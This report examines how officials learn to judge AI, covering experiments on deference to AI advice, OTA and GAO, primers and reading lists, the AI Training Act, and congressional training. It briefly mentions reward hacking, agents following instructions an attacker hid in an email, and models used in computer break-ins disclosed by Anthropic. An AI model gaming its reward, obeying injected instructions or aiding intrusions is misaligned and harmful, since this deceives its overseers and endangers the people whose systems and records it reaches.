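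The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Whether the changes were correct is a better sign of good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, about 50 percent of changes were correct at low levels of AI background and nearly 70 percent at high levels. This supports the case for AI literacy more directly than the curve does.

The participants were ordinary members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That argument doesn't apply to a general or a minister deciding whether to buy the system. The researchers also didn't teach the participants anything, so the experiment can't show that a course would have the same effect as the background people already had. If a course did have that effect, a short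 one could do harm, because an official who went from knowing nothing to knowing a little would defer to machines more than before.

### Future officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested a group closer to the people who will use such systems. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

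The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that the rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the source of the advice had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

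The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI, but once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to wrong advice could come from military training, from the kind of person West Point admits, or from the cadets' expectation that they will one day do such work for real. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

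The study also reports that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and infers that whatever kept the cadets from trusting AI too much did not stop them from distrusting it too much. The figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it. It covers 1,592 civilian rounds, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × the 45 percent of rounds that were of this kind, or about 1,580).

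### Can officials be taught to decide better?

The closest test of teaching officials taught them statistics rather than AI. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with an academy in Pakistan that trains "deputy ministers", civil servants who win their posts in a competitive exam. A lottery decided which of them got a textbook on telling cause from correlation and which got a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and discussed the lessons in a workshop.

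The researchers then asked the officials to choose between paying for deworming and building computer labs in schools, a choice the government faced at the time. They showed everyone a summary of a randomised trial that had found long-term benefits from deworming, and asked again. Among the officials trained in statistics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. The others did not respond to the evidence, and some moved their beliefs in the opposite direction. The trained officials were also willing to spend four times as much public money on randomised trials.

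They were probably not just trying to please the researchers, who had suggested that they choose the computer labs. Still, the course had taught them to value randomised trials, and the test measured whether they did. It does not show that they would make better decisions where no trial exists, as is usual with a new AI system. The course was also demanding. It counted for 5 percent of the academy's graduation requirements, and the officials' performance in it affected their later postings. A busy official who attends a briefing on AI has no comparable reason to study.

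Studies of officials and AI have mostly measured interest or approval. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021, in which the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Some messages offered facts about AI, and others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. A control group received only background on the think tank. The journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that facts raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories by 34 percent.

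An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. This shows that somebody in the office was curious, but not that a legislator learned anything or voted differently. Offices in states with well-resourced legislatures responded more, so this kind of outreach may be less likely to reach the legislators who have the least help.

Familiarity can also increase approval without improving judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 US local officials and found that those who used AI more were more supportive of self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Familiarity was also associated with approval of facial recognition and military surveillance. But their measure of AI use counted services such as Netflix, which recommend films by algorithm, and using these services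 does not qualify officials to judge autonomous surgery.

### Expert staff instead of expert members

The main rival view is that a legislature needs independent experts on its staff more than it needs members who understand AI. Voters choose legislators to represent them, and few will choose a computer scientist. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that this is the old problem of how to professionalise a legislature made up of amateurs.

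Congress once had its own agency for advice on technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the idea to the early 1960s, when members felt outmatched by the president's scientific advisers. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took advice on a programme from the scientists who had proposed it and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Committee leaders requested studies, and a board with members from both parties and both chambers oversaw the work. The office produced about 750 reports and papers in 23 years. *The OTA Legacy*, which the office published itself, describes them as deeper and more technical than the work of Congress's other support agencies.

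Critics said that OTA was slow and expensive, that some of its reports were biased, and that it duplicated work done elsewhere. In 1995 Congress, intent on shrinking government, stopped funding it. Speed would be a bigger problem now, because a two-year study of AI would describe outdated systems. But Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could revive the office by funding it. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who works with Hammond, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million.

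Some of OTA's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a bill that would write the team into law. But the *OTA* page of the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns to restore the office, reports that a House committee approved a proposal in June 2025 to cut GAO's funding by 49 percent.

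The rest of Congress's staff has shrunk as well. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites a count in which House committees had lost half of their employees since 1985 and Senate committees a fifth. Transformer reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies now fill part of the gap. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many issues besides AI. Many of the best-informed people work for these firms, at salaries that Congress cannot match. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a large financial interest in the rules on chip sales.

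Bartlett's complaint thus applies again, with companies in place of scientists. Horowitz and Kahn want officials to build strong partnerships with the people who make AI, but don't discuss what those people stand to gain.

### Judging the advice

Supporters of literacy can reply that somebody still has to judge what the experts say. The Pakistani experiment supports them, since officials without training received good evidence and did not act on it. Officials could also fail to act on an excellent report from a revived OTA. OTA's history also shows that an expert body survives only as long as politicians see its value. Kosar notes that Congress has the power to hire as many experts as it likes but does not seem interested in doing so.

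How much officials need to know themselves also depends on how quickly they must decide. An officer with seven seconds to identify an aircraft can't wait for a report the way a committee drafting a law can. Even an official with plenty of time has to notice that there is something to ask about. Suppose a contractor offers software that catches 99 percent of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest ones. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a million payments will include 100 frauds, of which the software will catch 99. It will also flag 9,999 honest payments, so about 99 of every 100 alerts will be false. GAO's analysts could work this out in a minute, but an official first has to suspect that "99 percent" leaves something out and ask them.

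## Who has used the primer, and how are officials taught about AI now?

The clearest record of anyone teaching with CNAS's primer comes from the National War College in Washington, which prepares officers and civil servants for senior posts, though even that record doesn't show that students read the primer.

### Who recommended it

In 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a plan for officer education that called for a deeper understanding of disruptive technologies. The dean of a senior service college asked one of its professors of strategy to work out what to teach, and the professor chose AI. The resulting article, *Educating Senior Service College Students on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Ward, 2021), lists pages 3 to 16 of the primer among "some readings to consider", but does not say whether the college assigned them.

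Ward writes in a note on the primer that it covers "unsupervised learning versus deep learning". A deep network can learn from data with or without labels, so the two are not alternatives. Scharre and Horowitz did not make this mistake, but an instructor who relied on Ward's note would teach it.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, recommended the primer as background for a workshop in September 2018, three months after CNAS published it (Loss, 2018, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*). The organisers wanted policymakers, scholars, engineers and companies to discuss whether AI would upset nuclear deterrence. The primer was one of seven readings for the first panel. Another was David Wolpert's 1996 proof that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across every possible task, which is much harder to follow without a background in mathematics. The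 bibliography does not record whether participants read the primer.

Some of the other citations come from Horowitz, who co-wrote the primer, or from CNAS, which published it. Horowitz and his colleagues quote the primer on the limits of narrow AI in their introduction to the *Policy Roundtable*. CNAS also published the 2019 strategy that cites the primer in its first endnote.

There is no known record of any agency using the primer to onboard national security staff.

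### Where it is missing

Several more recent reading lists leave the primer out. The *Emerging Technologies Reading List* (2026) from MIT's Seminar XXI, a programme for people in senior national security posts, starts with the first 26 pages of a 2023 primer from Harvard's Belfer Center. An MIT security course in autumn 2024 spent two sessions on AI and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, took its explanation of the technology from a 2017 *Scientific American* article about the "black box". The Army library at Fort Benning lists Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* but not the primer.

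These absences are weak evidence. The Army's Donovan Research Library calls its list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), "by no means comprehensive". A lecturer may also know a text but prefer another for a particular class. In spring 2020, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, an MIT course assigned CNAS's companion report on strategic competition for a class on rivalry between states, which the primer barely covers.

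The reading lists don't suggest that teachers dropped the primer because it was out of date. Seminar XXI assigns eight readings on AI, about 135 pages plus two articles, and only one of the eight is from later than 2023. In March 2026, the Army library still offered the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), which classes all current AI systems as narrow and reports general agreement that human-level AI is many decades away. An officer who starts with that report will learn the same outdated lesson that the primer teaches, stated more confidently.

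### What the other primers teach

Before Scharre and Horowitz's primer came out, CNAS compiled an *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Reading List* that includes a similar text, *Machine Learning for Policymakers* by Ben Buchanan and Taylor Miller, which the Belfer Center published in June 2017. *Machine Learning for Policymakers* concentrates on the part of AI where most of the recent progress had happened. The primer starts from AI as a whole and spends more of its length on accidents and attacks.

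Buchanan gave officials much less to remember in a 2020 paper on what he called the "AI triad". They need to know that machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. A government can affect all three ingredients by admitting or training the researchers who write algorithms, opening or restricting access to data, and controlling exports of chips and the machines that make them.

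The triad is better than the primer for an official who works on industrial policy or trade, because it shows where a government can intervene. It is less useful to an official deciding whether to field a system. Two contractors could use the same chips, similar data and the same algorithm, and one product could still fail in fog because nobody tested it there. The primer's chapters on brittleness and reward hacking would prompt an official to ask about such failures.

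The Congressional Research Service wrote its report for people who pass budgets and laws. The report explains machine learning in a few sentences and refers readers elsewhere for more detail. Most of it covers military uses, foreign competitors and the choices open to Congress. It also shows why vocabulary matters to officials. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020 that each military service defined AI differently, and that definitions sometimes varied within a service. As a result, the services were inconsistent about which projects they reported to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office meant to coordinate them. Congress had a related problem because the defence budget had no separate line for AI, and the spending was scattered under general headings.

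The Congressional Research Service also gives a better example of unexplained behaviour than the primer's school bus. Researchers examined a program that identified curtains in pictures and found that it looked first for a bed, not a window. Most of the training pictures with curtains showed bedrooms. The program could score well on a test made from similar pictures, and a buyer would not discover the flaw until the program was given a picture of curtains in an office.

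The service referred its readers to *Understanding AI Technology* for an explanation of the technology itself. Greg Allen, who had earlier written about AI for CNAS, wrote the guide for JAIC in April 2020. He addressed it to "non-technical managers, officers, and executives", an audience close to the one Scharre and Horowitz had in mind. By then the Pentagon had its own introduction and less need of one from a think tank. The Army library also lists Allen's guide.

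Readers of any short primer differ in how much they already know. The Mercatus Center guide therefore explains its subjects at two levels of depth, so a reader in a hurry can stop after the first and a more curious one can go on. Ward noticed the same differences among war college students. Some have advanced degrees in AI-related subjects, but Ward advises teachers to assume that the typical student or faculty member knows little about AI.

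The Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany sends its *AI Handbook* to all NATO commands and to defence ministries. The centre says the handbook should help commanders understand what AI is, how armed forces can use it and what difficulties it brings.

### Finding time in the timetable

Officials can choose whether to read a primer, but Congress tried to make the teaching more systematic. Section 256 of the defence authorisation act for 2020 told the secretary of defense to produce a strategy for educating service members in "relevant occupational fields" about AI. The curriculum had to cover the design of AI, its military uses, its biases and weaknesses, the ethics of using it, and software coding, which Horowitz and Kahn's proposal for officials also included.

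The Pentagon published its AI education strategy in September 2020. It divided the workforce into six groups according to what each person would do with AI, from building the systems to using them. One group, "Lead AI", was for senior leaders. Dividing people this way was a sensible improvement on a single text for every policymaker, because a general approving a programme and a sergeant operating the result need to know different things.

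Progress in the classroom was slower. According to Ward, the College of Information and Cyberspace was the only college at the National Defense University that taught AI in its core courses in academic year 2021. The other senior colleges mostly left it to electives and guest speakers, so a student who wasn't already interested could graduate without studying it.

The war college had little time for lessons on AI, because its ten-month course has to meet the requirements for joint military education and each new lesson has to replace an old one. Ward proposed two modest goals. Students should understand the vocabulary and concepts of AI and machine learning, and they should know their present and possible future uses and some of their limitations. A block of one or two lessons, with readings, a speaker and a seminar, would cover this. Some deans thought that would be enough to satisfy the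 Joint Chiefs.

Ward's seminar questions are more demanding than the goals. Ward asks which weakness, such as brittleness or bias, is the most worrying and why, and how well strategic leaders need to understand AI to make good decisions. The college evidently considered the second question open. Ward also suggests an exercise in which students choose the application most likely to disrupt national security, estimate when it will arrive, and say what the Pentagon should spend money on now. This would give teachers something to assess, because students would have to make and defend a judgement. But it would take more class time, and Ward leaves the decision to the people who run the colleges.

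NSCAI, the commission on which Robert Work served, proposed larger changes in its final report of March 2021. It called for a Digital Service Academy, a university whose graduates would owe the government several years of civilian work. It also proposed a reserve corps of technologists who would serve part-time, and urged the armed forces to teach digital skills to junior leaders and include emerging technologies in officers' education. The academy and the reserve corps were meant mainly to supply experts. Horowitz and Kahn had warned in War on the Rocks that educating officials is a different challenge from recruiting experts into government, and that success at one does not bring success at the other.

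### Training by law

The AI Training Act, which became law in October 2022, extended training to civilian agencies. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, to set up a programme for the people who buy and manage technology, including contracting officers, programme managers, and staff who plan or test systems. These were good people to train. A contracting officer may never make policy, but is likely to hear a supplier promise "99 percent" accuracy and have to decide what to ask next.

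The required subjects resemble the primer's contents. Students are to learn how AI works, what it could do for the government, what risks it poses, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and how to reduce them. Unlike CNAS, OMB must update its material at least every two years, but a course can become outdated sooner. One written in October 2022, the month the act passed, would not have covered ChatGPT, which was released a few weeks later.

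Taxpayers fund the programme, and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, has organised lectures for it with universities. The act sets no number of hours and does not require an exam. It tells OMB to track participation and collect feedback from participants. This can show whether a course is popular, but a contracting officer could enjoy the lectures and still accept the same weak evidence from suppliers. A better measure would be to give trained and untrained officers the same flawed proposal and count how many in each group find the flaw. That would cost little, and the Pakistani experiment with deputy ministers shows that a government academy can run something similar.

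In April 2025, an OMB memorandum added a narrower requirement for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that operators of these systems are suitably trained on the particular product. This should help with the failures the primer attributes to misunderstandings between user and machine, as in the crash of flight 447. It does less for senior officials who approve the purchase of a system but don't operate it.

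### Teaching Congress

These rules do not apply to Congress, where staff learn about AI largely from outside organisations. The best-known programme is Stanford University's boot camp, most recently held in August 2026. Since 2022, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has invited congressional staff from both parties to the campus for about three days of classes with its researchers. The boot camp lasts longer than Ward's two lessons, and staff meet people they can call when they need advice on a bill. But they have to leave their offices to attend, so it can reach only a small share of the thousands who work for Congress.

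POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernise, works with individual offices instead. An office-level session brings together the people who must agree on how to use a tool. If only one aide attends a course, the office loses that knowledge when the aide leaves, and congressional staff change jobs often.

Fellowships instead bring in people who already have expertise. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Foundation for American Innovation also runs a fellowship. A fellow can review a draft bill the afternoon it arrives, which no course enables a busy legislator to do. But when the fellowship ends, the office may be no better informed than before unless it hires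 the fellow or someone there has learned from them.

Philanthropic money pays for much of this, which raises the same question about funders' influence as the briefings that AI companies sponsor. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress while Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding the programme. A foundation does not sell chips or models, so it lacks a company's financial motive, but it can still have firm views about which dangers matter most. A legislator who relies on a fellow should therefore know who pays the stipend.

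No published evaluation seems to compare the decisions of offices that took part in these programmes with those of similar offices that did not. Such a comparison would be hard to do well because offices that apply are probably more interested in AI to begin with, and a good vote on an AI bill is hard to define. A programme with more applicants than places could at least choose among the qualified ones by lottery and later test both groups on a sample bill or a company's claims.

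Staff also learn about AI by using it. NPR reported in September 2026 that Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced tools they are debating. There are good reasons for caution, since a system that can open files and send messages could leak a constituent's records or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. But the restriction means that staff get to know AI mainly as something that answers questions. An aide who has only asked a chatbot to summarise a bill has not seen models work for hours with access to other computers, as they did in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. The Senate could let staff try the more advanced tools on invented records, using computers with no connection to its network.
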